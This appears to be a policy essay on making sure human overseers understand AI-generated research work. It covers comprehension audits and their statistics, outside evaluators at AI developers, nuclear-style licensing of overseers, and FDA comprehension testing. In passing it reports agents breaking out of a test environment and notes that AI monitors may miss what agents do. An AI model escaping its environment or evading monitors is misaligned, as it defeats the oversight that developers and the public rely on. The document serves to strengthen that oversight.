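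In a second invented case, an engineer ran an evaluation twice because the first run showed a six-point swing on one benchmark. The engineer lists three plausible causes, admits not knowing which is right, and can't justify excluding the first result. The team passes the audit but is advised to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues want audits to fail people for not understanding their work, and to address poor scientific judgement through coaching. This gives staff less reason to hide mistakes, but poor judgement can be hard to distinguish from a lack of understanding, as this case shows.

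### Grades, appeals and what a failure stops

A contribution passes if at least one person can adequately answer each question about it. It fails if the auditors find a single critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers in an important area. It passes conditionally if the gaps are in less critical parts or result from a colleague's departure, and a manager is then responsible for closing them by a deadline.

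The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. It can then appeal to a review board, which could be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so an appeal doesn't give the team extra time to study. Any restrictions stay in force until the board decides.

After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use. Repeated failures bring wider restrictions on the unit. The effect of one failure therefore varies greatly. If three other teams had taken models from the harness's queue, all three might have to wait. Auditors would face the most pressure to be lenient about shared tools, where a misunderstanding also does the most damage.

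### How many audits it takes

Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. The chance that one chosen at random passes is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability *P* of finding at least one failure is whatever remains, so

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. For a failure rate of 10% and a 90% chance of detection, this is 2.303 divided by 0.105, or 21.9, so the auditors need 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

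| True failure rate | Audits for 50% detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a company's staff can't understand a quarter of its work, auditing seventeen contributions every three months would almost certainly reveal the problem. Finding rarer failures would take many more audits.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they catch only 70%, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 7%, and they need 32 audits for a 90% chance of detection. With 22 audits, the chance is about 80%. Auditors can also wrongly fail teams that do understand their work. If this happens to 2% of such teams, 22 audits of a company with no real problem would produce at least one failure 36% of the time. A single failure should therefore lead to more audits before anyone draws conclusions about the whole company.

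The formula also treats failures as independent, but they probably cluster, since colleagues share habits and deadlines. Suppose a tenth of the teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of theirs. If 22 audits cover only five teams, the chance of finding a failure is 41%, which is the chance that at least one of the five belongs to that tenth.

Finding no failures in a small sample of audits doesn't show that failures are rare. If 22 random audits find none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13% at 95% confidence, because at that rate 22 passes in a row would happen one time in twenty. If the auditors catch only 70% of failures, the rate could be as high as about 18%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a company would need 59 audits with no failures, even with auditors who caught every failure.

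Trends are even harder to detect. Three failures in 22 audits are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%. A company that goes from three failures one quarter to one the next has no good evidence that it has improved.

### Choosing which contributions to audit

A random sample supports conclusions about the whole company, but it is as likely to include a minor dashboard as the code that filters dangerous training data. A stratified sample takes some contributions from every team, which helps when poor understanding is concentrated in a few teams. Suppose two teams out of twenty understand nothing they produce. One audit per team will reach both, whereas 20 audits drawn at random across equally productive teams have a 12% chance of missing both.

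Auditors can also sample more heavily where they expect failures. Suppose a decline in review comments flags a fifth of all contributions, and 25% of the flagged contributions would fail an audit, compared with 5% of the others. The overall failure rate is then 9%, and 22 random audits have an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. If the auditors instead take twelve contributions from the flagged group and ten at random from all contributions, the chance rises to about 99%. If the flags don't predict failure, the chance is still 87%, the same as with random sampling.

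However, they have lost precision. Only the ten random audits can be used to estimate the company's overall failure rate, and ten clean audits are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. The twelve flagged ones can't be added to the estimate, because the auditors chose them for looking bad. Bodkin and colleagues sensibly want the results of the two groups reported separately. If a company mixed them, it could appear to get worse only because its auditors had got better at spotting trouble.

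The auditors should also keep their discretion. A company that knows which indicator attracts an audit can ask its reviewers to leave more comments.

### What a pilot would cost, and what developers have allowed so far

Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, with two external auditors working full-time. After a two-week introduction, the auditors would complete two audits a week. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of their time, or about 45 hours for each ninety-minute meeting. It would also take 150 hours of staff time, plus the developer's work in training the auditors and giving them access. The main constraint is finding people who can read an unfamiliar training system well enough to question the engineers who built it.

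The pilot wouldn't halt any work. Its success criteria include that, at least 90% of the time, auditors finish preparing within the time allowed and meetings take place on schedule. Because outright failures may be too rare to study, the pilot would also record small gaps in understanding and compare them with the proxy indicators.

No developer appears to have announced such a pilot, but several have begun giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR was starting to get "employee-like access". METR's assessment of the pace of the company's research, which ended later that month, took nearly as long as the proposed pilot would, but METR interviewed only about 15 employees. The pilot's 22 audits, with four people at each, would fill 88 seats.

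OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of a pledge the chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

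Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They will see internal evaluations, past transcripts and at least one unreleased model, but they will not examine whether OpenAI's researchers understand their own work.

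A comprehension audit would need longer and broader access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies at four levels. Bodkin and colleagues think the second level, which gives auditors deep access for months, would be enough.

### Auditors who depend on the company they audit

Auditors who rely on a developer for money or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would rotate auditors and have a review board oversee them. Preferably, they would also make audits mandatory and stop companies from choosing their auditors. They concede that today's evaluators depend mostly on the voluntary cooperation of a few developers, which leaves the evaluators' willingness to report failures "in doubt".

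Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It has some protection, because it can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate.

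These safeguards may be enough for a report. A comprehension audit puts more pressure on them because a failing grade delays a release, and even a month's delay can lose a company a great deal of money. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back would find it easier to give a conditional pass than a failing grade. Voluntary audits could therefore produce useful reporting metrics well before anyone should rely on them to stop work.

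### Cramming and blame

Engineers might also learn the material between the notice and the meeting. Short notice makes this harder, and follow-up questions should expose rehearsed answers. Auditors can look for dated evidence of earlier understanding, such as a design note or a question the engineer asked an agent before approving its work.

How well this works depends on how many days' notice the engineers get, which Bodkin and colleagues leave open. An engineer with a good AI tutor can learn a lot about a harness over a weekend. A pilot could measure the problem by sending stand-ins to some meetings. These would be engineers from elsewhere in the company who never worked on the contribution and had only the notice period to study it. The auditors wouldn't know which teams were genuine, so someone else would have to check attendance at those meetings. If the stand-ins passed as often as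 the real teams, the audit would be measuring how fast people learn.

Stand-ins would also help interpret a pilot that found no gaps. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a result could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit doesn't detect ignorance. If the auditors failed the stand-ins and passed everyone else, the first explanation would be much more likely.

People may also worry that audits would punish engineers for a company's decision to produce more than anyone can read. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team answers collectively, that an executive has to correct any failure, and that managers must not use the results in performance reviews. They also think audits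 would give engineers an argument against pressure to delegate more and more work to agents.

The rules would help, but colleagues whose release is on hold will know which engineer's meeting caused the delay. In a team of two, collective responsibility does little to protect that engineer. A company could reduce the pressure by recording, with each failure, how much output the team had to approve and how much time it had, so that the report also covers the people who set the workload and deadlines.

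Engineers who know they may be audited could understand their work better as a result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. It is not known how a small chance of an audit each year would affect engineers.

### Whether two auditors would give the same grade

Oral examinations have often produced unreliable scores. The National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States gave up its bedside oral examination in the 1960s, largely because examiners agreed too little about the candidates. A score can depend on how strict the examiner is and on whether the candidate happens to be asked about the one topic they know. A comprehension audit reduces the role of luck in the choice of topic, since the team has to know only its own contribution rather than a whole field.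 Some luck remains, because ninety minutes of questions can cover only a fraction of a large system.

The second invented case shows how graders could differ. Its engineer passes despite being unable to justify excluding a result, but the grading guide fails a team that can't explain how it made "a key finding or process decision". One auditor could see the exclusion as a lapse of judgement, while another could see it as a key process decision and fail the team.

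The pilot would have its two auditors grade separately before comparing notes, and would count at least 90% agreement as success. That bar is lower than it looks. If each auditor passed 95% of topics at random, without listening to a word, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The pilot should also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

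When 95% of topics pass, even two auditors who agree on 96% of them get a kappa of only about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If a third auditor graded some of the recordings, the results would show whether the first two, who prepared together, had merely come to share the same opinions.

Auditors also have to avoid marking people down for being nervous, having a disability or working in a second language. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to allow time for answers and repeat each one back to check that they understood it. This takes minutes, but it also reduces the chance that two auditors grade different versions of an answer.

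### Making everyone explain

A company could instead ask for an explanation of every contribution. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 conference, where every paper submitted needs a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and the organisers fear talks by authors who can't answer basic questions.

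STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video with the speaker visible. Authors may use AI to make the slides but must give the talk themselves. If they don't upload a video, the paper is withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, the written paper remains the main object of review.

Requiring a video for every submission means nobody is spared by chance, and it needs no sampling mathematics. But STOC listed 1,665 submissions in early November, before the video deadline. At 20 to 30 minutes each, that would be between 555 and 833 hours of video, much of which reviewers may never open. Most of the work falls on authors. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on each video the conference has requested since 2020, though those were polished productions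 for the public and the new ones needn't be.

Reviewers also can't ask a recording follow-up questions. The lead of the harness team could have made an excellent video, because their description of the design was fluent and mostly right. An author can rehearse or read out a script that an AI wrote, and a reviewer who suspects this can only judge the delivery. There are no results yet, since STOC will notify authors in February 2027.

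Software could ask the follow-up questions instead. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes university exams run by a voice agent and proposes attaching a short oral check to every assignment. The marginal cost is around a dollar for ten minutes, and instructors review the roughly 3% of exams that an automatic rule flags. At that price, a developer could question its engineers about every contribution. But the agent had only summaries of the students' projects, so it couldn't have asked the harness team to point to the line of code. A developer could give it the code, but would then rely on an AI to judge whether people understand what another AI wrote.

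Recordings would be more useful alongside audits than in place of them. A team could record ten minutes of explanation when it approves a contribution, before anyone knows whether an audit will follow. The auditors would then have evidence of what the team understood when it approved the contribution. If the harness lead had said on the recording that unfinished runs don't count, the auditors could have checked that claim against the code before the meeting.

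## Examining and licensing overseers

Licensing tests people before they take charge of a system, whereas a comprehension audit questions a team about work it has already done. The United States has long licensed nuclear reactor operators in this way, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes its rules and many of the results. Apart from supervised trainees, anyone who works a reactor's controls or directs the people who do needs a licence under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026).

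Applicants must pass a written test and an operating test. The written test has 75 multiple-choice questions, and senior operators, who direct the others, answer 25 more. The company that runs the plant trains the applicants. It can also either write the examination for the NRC to approve or ask the NRC to write it, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024).

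### From 28,000 items to 75 questions

The questions come from a job analysis, a systematic list of what the work involves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, identified nearly 800 tasks and more than 28,000 items of knowledge and ability. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, the manual for these examinations, explains that many items were too elementary or too specific to test. The NRC also left out items that matter for a plant's efficiency but not its safety. Experienced operators and examiners then rated each remaining item's importance to safety.

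Examiners can't test the whole list, so they take a systematic sample and treat the score as an estimate of how much of the rest the applicant knows. A company can't exclude an item just because its course didn't cover it. An AI developer would need the same rule, since its course would probably give the least coverage to the parts of its system that its staff understand worst.

The manual recommends questions that make applicants reason. Its example is cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form inside a pump and collapse. Defining the term is easy, so a better question describes a pump that has fluctuating discharge pressure and sounds as if marbles are rattling inside it, and asks what is wrong. Similarly, an examiner could show an AI overseer a benchmark score that jumped overnight and ask what to check. This would be more useful than asking the overseer to define data contamination, in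 which test questions leak into a model's training data.

### The operating test

In the walkthrough part of the operating test, the applicant performs or talks through individual tasks, such as starting a diesel generator and connecting it to the grid. The examiner has a written description of the required end state and the steps the applicant must get right. In some tasks the usual method fails partway through, and the applicant has to find an acceptable alternative.

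The other part takes place in a simulator, usually one that copies the plant's control room. The simulator must respond as the plant would and use a model of the reactor's most recent fuel load. An operating test generally has three to five scenarios, each with at least two critical tasks. Applicants who make more than one critical error fail, according to an NRC presentation on the grading rules.

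Even these examinations contain mistakes. NRC staff checked 14 operating tests for the *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) and found two critical tasks that nobody could fail. The crew had to complete one of them before a certain step in the emergency procedure, but the scenario made it impossible to reach that step until the task was done.

Staff also found flaws in nine of 96 questions on basic theory. One came from a general bank and covered what a temperature sensor would show if its circuit broke, but the sensors at the applicants' plant had more complex wiring and behaved differently. Examiners who write questions about "AI agents" in general could easily make the same mistake about a particular developer's system.

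### A licence for one plant

A reactor operator's licence names the plant and the controls it covers. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company. To remain active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty.

Operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years. A nuclear regulator would have a good chance of catching someone like the recruiter who had forgotten the spring training by autumn. These were the rules in July 2026, but the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists Part 55 among the regulations the agency plans to revise.

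Pilots are similarly licensed for particular aircraft. In the United States, the captain of a large or jet-powered aircraft needs a qualification for that type, called a type rating. One type can include several versions, so somebody has to decide when a new version differs enough to require more training. Pilots with a rating for the earlier Boeing 737 could fly the 737 MAX after a short computer course, which didn't mention new software that could push the nose down. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and US regulators later required simulator training. Boeing had wanted to avoid simulator training because it would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. An AI developer would have a similar reason to describe a new model as a minor update.

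### Where the pass mark comes from

Many licensing bodies set a pass mark with the Angoff method. Each expert on a panel estimates, for each question, the probability that a candidate who is only just competent would answer correctly. The panel averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

Suppose a paper has 20 questions. The panel's average estimate is 0.9 for eight of them, 0.8 for another eight and 0.6 for the last four. The pass mark is then 7.2 + 6.4 + 2.4 = 16. If a more demanding panel rated every question 0.05 higher, the pass mark would be 17.

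The NRC instead fixes the pass mark at 80% and asks exam authors to write a test on which a minimally qualified applicant would score at least that. The manual compares estimating this applicant's score to other ways of setting pass marks, and recommends questions that 70% to 90% of applicants would answer correctly. A fixed mark is easy to explain, but its meaning depends on how well exam authors judge the difficulty of their own questions. Senior operator applicants also need 70% on their additional questions, and examiners don't round scores up.

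Even a sensible pass mark will sometimes pass the wrong people. If an applicant has probability *p* of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the applicant gets right. If *p* equals the share of the material the applicant knows, the chances of passing are:

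| Share of material known | 16 needed out of 20 | 60 needed out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 4% |
| 80% | 63% | 57% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.7% |

A longer paper is much better at separating the 70% applicant from the 90% applicant, but it helps little in judging someone whose ability is right at the pass mark. Raising the pass mark on the short paper to 17 would cut the weaker applicant's chance of passing to 11%, but the stronger applicant would fail 13% of the time instead of 4%.

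The table also does not account for guessing. With four options per question, someone who knows 70% of the material and guesses the rest will get 77.5% right on average. That person passes the short paper 52% of the time and the long one 36% of the time. A multiple-choice paper should therefore be long, and applicants should also have to take a practical test.

The consequences depend on who applies. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants know 90% of the material and the other 10 know 70%. With the short paper and no guessing, about two of the weaker applicants would pass and about four of the stronger ones would fail. About a third of those who failed should have passed, so the developer should offer a retake before removing anyone from their job.

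### Whether licensing makes reactors safer

According to the NRC review, 97.1% of applicants passed the NRC's examinations between April 2022 and June 2024. The pass rate was 97.5% on the written part, where the average score was 89.7%, and 99.7% on the operating test.

These figures alone can't show whether the training is good or the examination is easy. Companies put people forward only after certifying that they have completed the training, so weak trainees may drop out before the examination. Applicants who fail can apply again after two months. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General judged the agency's oversight of the examinations effective and reliable, but it audited the process and didn't compare safety with and without licences.

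Such a comparison would be hard to make because every commercial reactor in the country uses licensed operators. In a review, the NRC did check whether inspectors were finding problems that examinations should have prevented. In 2023, only six of 466 inspection findings related to training, and none pointed to weak knowledge of basic theory. But the review describes a reactor startup in December 2022 in which licensed operators withdrew the control rods too far and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast power could rise.

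The operators on duty during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island were licensed, but the presidential commission that investigated found their training seriously deficient. Simulators and training improved afterwards, along with equipment and procedures, so nobody can say how much of the later safety record is due to licensing. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing found that most research showed no improvement in quality or safety, although it cautioned that quality is hard to measure.

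Repeated practical tests on the actual system probably help reactor operators, because the operators rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face. But a regulator that wanted to license AI overseers couldn't cite the nuclear industry as proof that licences prevent accidents.

### A draft licence for overseers of AI research

The NRC licenses the people who work a reactor's controls, which Part 55 defines as the devices that directly affect its reactivity or power. In automated AI research, the closest equivalents are decisions that let agents do more, or that change how a developer trains and tests its models. A licence modelled on the nuclear one might look like this:

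| | Reactor operator | Overseer of AI research (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | People who work the controls or direct those who do | People who can start a large training run, widen agents' permissions or accept changes to training and testing code |
| Written paper | 75 questions, with 80% to pass | 75 questions, answered without AI |
| Practical test | Walkthrough and simulator | Explaining part of the code, then supervising agents in a copy of the research system |
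| Scope | One plant | One developer's system, with an endorsement for each main model |
| Recent practice | At least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter | A minimum number of hours a quarter reading agents' code and logs |
| Renewal | Every six years, with annual operating tests | Every two years, with practical tests every six months and a short test on each new main model |

#### Who would write the questions

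The developer's engineers know the system best, but they work for the company that needs the licences. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026) gives a procedure for new types of reactor, which may have no operating history. The company lists the tasks, and experts can rate each one for importance, frequency, difficulty and risk. The company then shows which test covers each task, and a specialist in training, workplace psychology or human factors checks that the tests suit what they measure.

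A developer could follow the same steps, with an outside body choosing the final questions. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people, requires such a body to analyse the job, assess candidates fairly and reliably, and guard against conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when one organisation both trains and certifies. It doesn't specify what an AI overseer should know, so meeting the standard would show that the certifier was well run but not that it asked the right questions.

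#### What would replace the simulator

Examiners could replay the logs of a real project with an error added, as in a seeded-fault trial. Every candidate would face the same case, but the recorded agents couldn't react if a candidate stepped in. Live agents could, but they don't behave the same way twice, so one candidate might get a much easier test than another. A reasonable compromise is to replay the logs until the fault appears and then let live agents take over. Examiners would decide beforehand what counts as passing, such as stopping the run and tracing every model it affected within 30 minutes. They would also need to try the test on people who don't know the system, to make sure it's possible to fail.

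A simulator can include only failures that somebody has thought of. The NRC manual tells exam authors to use reports of real events, including those at other plants. Examiners of AI overseers would need developers to share their incidents too. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July, every developer could have added a similar scenario to its practical test, but only if it had enough detail about what the overseers saw at the time.

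#### How long the licence would last

A course for new nuclear operators can last about 18 months, and NRC staff spend up to about 280 hours developing most examinations. If an AI developer replaced its main model every four months, trainees on a course of that length would see four new models before their examination.

The draft therefore separates the core licence from an endorsement for each model. The endorsement test could take an hour and cover only what had changed, such as new permissions or newly discovered failures. An outside examiner should decide whether a change is large enough to require the test, because the developer would have the same incentive Boeing had to call the change minor.

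#### Whether there is anything stable to examine

Part 55 lists 14 subjects for the written exam, including reactor theory, radiation safety and the principles of heat transfer. Much of this is physics, which won't change before the licence expires. An overseer of AI research also needs some lasting knowledge, including statistics, experimental design, computer security and the ways test scores can be misleading. An examiner could write good questions on these subjects now, but someone could answer all of them correctly without knowing how a particular developer's agents tend to fail.

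An overseer's knowledge of the current system may go out of date quickly. Suppose each new model changes the right answers to a random 10% of the exam questions. An overseer who once knew every answer and has learned nothing since would score 90% after one new model, 81% after two and 73% after three. With a new model every four months, this overseer would fall below the 80% pass mark within a year. A developer could measure the real rate of change by asking experts to answer an old exam again after each release. If few answers changed, annual testing might be enough. If a third changed each time, a written exam would be out of date almost as soon as it was approved, and examiners should rely on practical tests instead.

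### Letting developers examine their own staff

The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors include a lighter arrangement. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that some plants that don't need people to carry out core safety functions can use "generally licensed" operators. The company trains and examines these operators itself. Under eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026), the NRC must approve the programme and be given the chance to attend examinations. Operators who fail requalification can't return to their duties until they complete any necessary retraining and pass.

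Reactors are a weak precedent for an AI developer arguing that automatic monitors make its research system just as safe without people. A reactor can rely on physical features that engineers can analyse and test in advance, such as cooling that needs no power, whereas many AI monitors are themselves AI models and may miss the same problems as the agents they monitor. The lighter arrangement could still be a practical start, since few regulators have enough specialists to examine every overseer themselves.

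No government appears to have proposed a licence for individual overseers of AI research in 2025 or 2026. Professional bodies such as IAPP and ISACA offer certificates in AI governance and auditing, but these cover general knowledge rather than a particular developer's system. Even someone who held the draft licence might not understand everything they approve. The lead of the experiment harness could have earned it and still been wrong about what happened to unfinished runs, so a developer would also need comprehension audits.

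Before making a licence compulsory, a developer could test whether the training and examination help by putting a randomly chosen half of its overseers through both, then giving all overseers the same seeded-fault trial. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% of faults found would require at least 90 planted faults in each group, and more if each overseer reviewed several, because one person's results tend to be similar. If the licensed half did no better, the developer should change the course or the examination before requiring the licence.

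## Testing whether instructions are understood: the FDA's methods

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often makes manufacturers responsible for ensuring that people understand their products, whereas a licensing examination expects the person to learn a system, however confusing it is. Before a company can sell certain medical devices, or switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale, the FDA expects it to test the product with people like those who will use it. If they misunderstand it, the company normally has to improve the design or the label. The FDA has separate procedures for devices and drugs, and only the drug procedure uses numerical targets.

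### Watching people use a device

The FDA's main guidance for devices is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The manufacturer first lists critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if done wrong or skipped. It identifies them by working through each step of using the device and studying known problems with similar products. Severity counts for more than probability because nobody can estimate well how often people will make a given mistake. Many mistakes are found only by watching people use the device.

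Early designs go through small, informal tests in which participants may think aloud. The last test, called human factors validation, is stricter. The device must be in its final form, the participants must resemble the real users, and they must attempt every critical task. They work alone in realistic conditions, which might include dim lighting or several alarms at once. The instructions are available if real users would have them, but nobody tells participants to read them. If real users would receive training, participants get the same training, then wait from an hour to several days so that the test accounts for forgetting.

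Some critical tasks depend on knowledge that an observer can't see. For example, a nurse may need to know never to use a device in an oxygen-rich room, a situation that would be hard to stage convincingly. Testers therefore ask about such knowledge directly, using open and neutral questions.

After the test, researchers interview each participant about every error and every "close call", in which the participant nearly caused harm but recovered. The guidance gives an invented example of a pump that delivers fluid through a tube into a patient. Three participants began purging the tube while it was still connected to the patient, and said in interviews that the options on the screen had confused them. Two others had found the screen just as confusing but had happened to choose correctly, so a count of errors would have missed their confusion. The manufacturer redesigned the screen, and nobody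 made the error in the next test.

The FDA prefers changes to the design over changes to instructions or training, since users may not have the instructions at hand and may forget what they learned. A manufacturer that responds to a bad result by clarifying the manual or adding training has to show with new test data that the change works. AI developers would benefit from the same rule, because adding a page to the documentation is usually the easiest response to a mistake.

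### What fifteen participants can show

The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. The number comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Faulkner drew repeated samples from the 60 to see what share of the known problems each would have found. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%.

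A test with 15 participants is enough to find most of the faults that affect many users, but far too small to show that errors are rare. By the zero-failure formula used for comprehension audits, if none of the 15 fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. A test of this size has a 21% chance of missing a mistake that one user in ten makes, and a 46% chance of missing a mistake that one in twenty makes. Fifteen successful attempts therefore don't show that staff can reliably stop an AI agent in an emergency.

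The FDA avoids this problem by not using the test to estimate a rate. It sets no pass mark, and expects the manufacturer to find the cause of every error that could do serious harm. An error can remain only if the manufacturer shows that the risk can't practically be reduced further and that the device's benefits outweigh it. According to slides from a National Academies board, the FDA rejects targets such as having 90% of first-time users program a pump in under five minutes. Some manufacturers had reported beating their targets without accounting for the failures. Fourteen successes out of 15 would beat a 90% target, but the FDA would still want to know why the fifteenth person failed.

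The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2026 with new definitions and a shorter section on paperwork. Its expectations for validation testing haven't fundamentally changed, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

### Asking people what a label means

A company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription has to show that people can use it safely with only the label. The first step is usually a label comprehension study. *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes the FDA's guidance on these studies, which the agency still listed as final in March 2026.

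The company first chooses its primary communication objectives, the messages that would do the most harm if people misunderstood them. Before the study starts, it sets a target for the percentage of participants who answer correctly on each one. Secondary objectives, such as general advice on diet, need no target. The company meets a target only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval reaches it. With a target of 90% and 477 participants, for example, about 93% have to answer correctly.

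Participants keep the label in front of them and apply it to short scenarios. An interviewer might describe a pregnant woman who wants to take the drug and ask whether that is okay. Someone who guessed would be right half the time, so the interviewer also asks why. The guidance warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer will pick it because it sounds responsible. A test of AI overseers would have the same problem if it offered "escalate to the safety team" as an answer.

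Participants must include people with limited literacy, whose results the company reports separately. The FDA typically asks for about a third of the sample.

The guidance states that these studies don't predict behaviour, and the FDA uses two other kinds of study to predict it. In a self-selection study, people read the label and decide whether the drug is suitable for them, given their health. In an actual-use study, they take the drug home and use it.

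### How the Opill label did

Opill is a daily contraceptive pill that the FDA first approved for prescription use in 1973, under another name. In 2022 its maker applied to sell it without a prescription. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, by Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues (2025), describes the main label study, which interviewed 703 people aged 11 to 50 by video. In a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA (2023) based its figures on 477 participants who had not discussed the label beforehand. There were 14 primary objectives, each with a target of 90%, and the label missed seven of them. These are some of the results:

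| Message on the label | Answered correctly (95% confidence interval) | Target met? |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet every day | 99% (98–100%) | Yes |
| Start the next pack without a break | 92% (89–94%) | No |
| Ask a doctor first about bleeding between periods | 86% (83–89%) | No |
| Do not use if you have ever had breast cancer | 84% (80–87%) | No |
| Use a condom for two days after a late or missed tablet | 83% (80–87%) | No |
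| Do not use as an emergency contraceptive | 76% (71–79%) | No |

The rule is strict. For example, more than 90% of participants understood the message about starting the next pack, but the sample was too small to rule out a true comprehension rate of 89%.

Comprehension also differed widely between readers, which the overall figures didn't show. Among people with normal literacy, 81% understood that Opill isn't an emergency contraceptive, compared with 56% of those with limited literacy. The company hadn't made this message a primary objective, although the FDA had told it to. An AI developer that chose its own comprehension objectives could likewise leave out the one its staff were most likely to fail.

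Comprehension scores also depend on who marks the answers. In a separate study of the leaflet inside the box, the company calculated that 93% of people understood what to do if sex repeatedly caused bleeding. The FDA's reviewers scored the same answers at 82%. Users are supposed to see a doctor and keep taking the pill in the meantime, but many participants mentioned only seeing a doctor.

### Understanding a warning and acting on it

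Understanding and behaviour can differ greatly, as they did for the warning about bleeding. In the label study, 86% of participants could apply the warning to a scenario. But in the self-selection study, more than half of those with unexplained bleeding who hadn't discussed it with a doctor said Opill was suitable for them.

The comparison is imperfect because the two studies involved different people, the self-selection study used an earlier wording of the warning, and few participants had this kind of bleeding. Still, one plausible reason for the gap is that someone may know that unexplained bleeding is a reason to see a doctor, but not think of their own bleeding as unexplained. The FDA requires self-selection studies partly because people can understand a label without realising that it applies to them.

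For breast cancer, by contrast, correct decisions were more common than correct understanding. Only 84% of participants in the label study understood the warning, but 95% of 206 women with current or past breast cancer correctly decided against the pill, according to Murry's (2023) *Decisional Memorandum*, which explains the FDA's final decision. The women may have paid closer attention, or their doctors may already have warned them about hormones. Only 5% of them had limited literacy, so the result may be too optimistic. A company couldn't have predicted either group's decisions from the comprehension scores.

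People can also understand an instruction, know that it applies to them and ignore it. The device guidance describes a test of a blood glucose meter in which several participants pricked a finger without disinfecting it first. They explained, "that's just not how I do it." They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection, so a clearer warning wouldn't have helped. Similarly, an engineer may know that agents' summaries can be wrong and still approve them unread at the end of a long day.

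The actual-use study was meant to show whether people took Opill every day, which is essential for it to work. For up to 24 weeks, 883 people recorded their tablets in an electronic diary, but 30% reported taking more tablets than they had received. Of the rest, 39% reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day. Murry thought most had probably over-reported rather than taken extra pills, and suggested the diary's design, confusing prompts or payments to participants as possible causes, but nobody found a definite one. The FDA therefore couldn't tell how many people would take one tablet a day, even though almost everyone in the label study knew to do so.

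The FDA still approved Opill in July 2023, after its advisers voted unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many people who might buy the pill were using less effective contraception or none. The FDA describes its comprehension targets as aims rather than automatic "hard stops", and weighs a missed target against everything else it knows about the drug.

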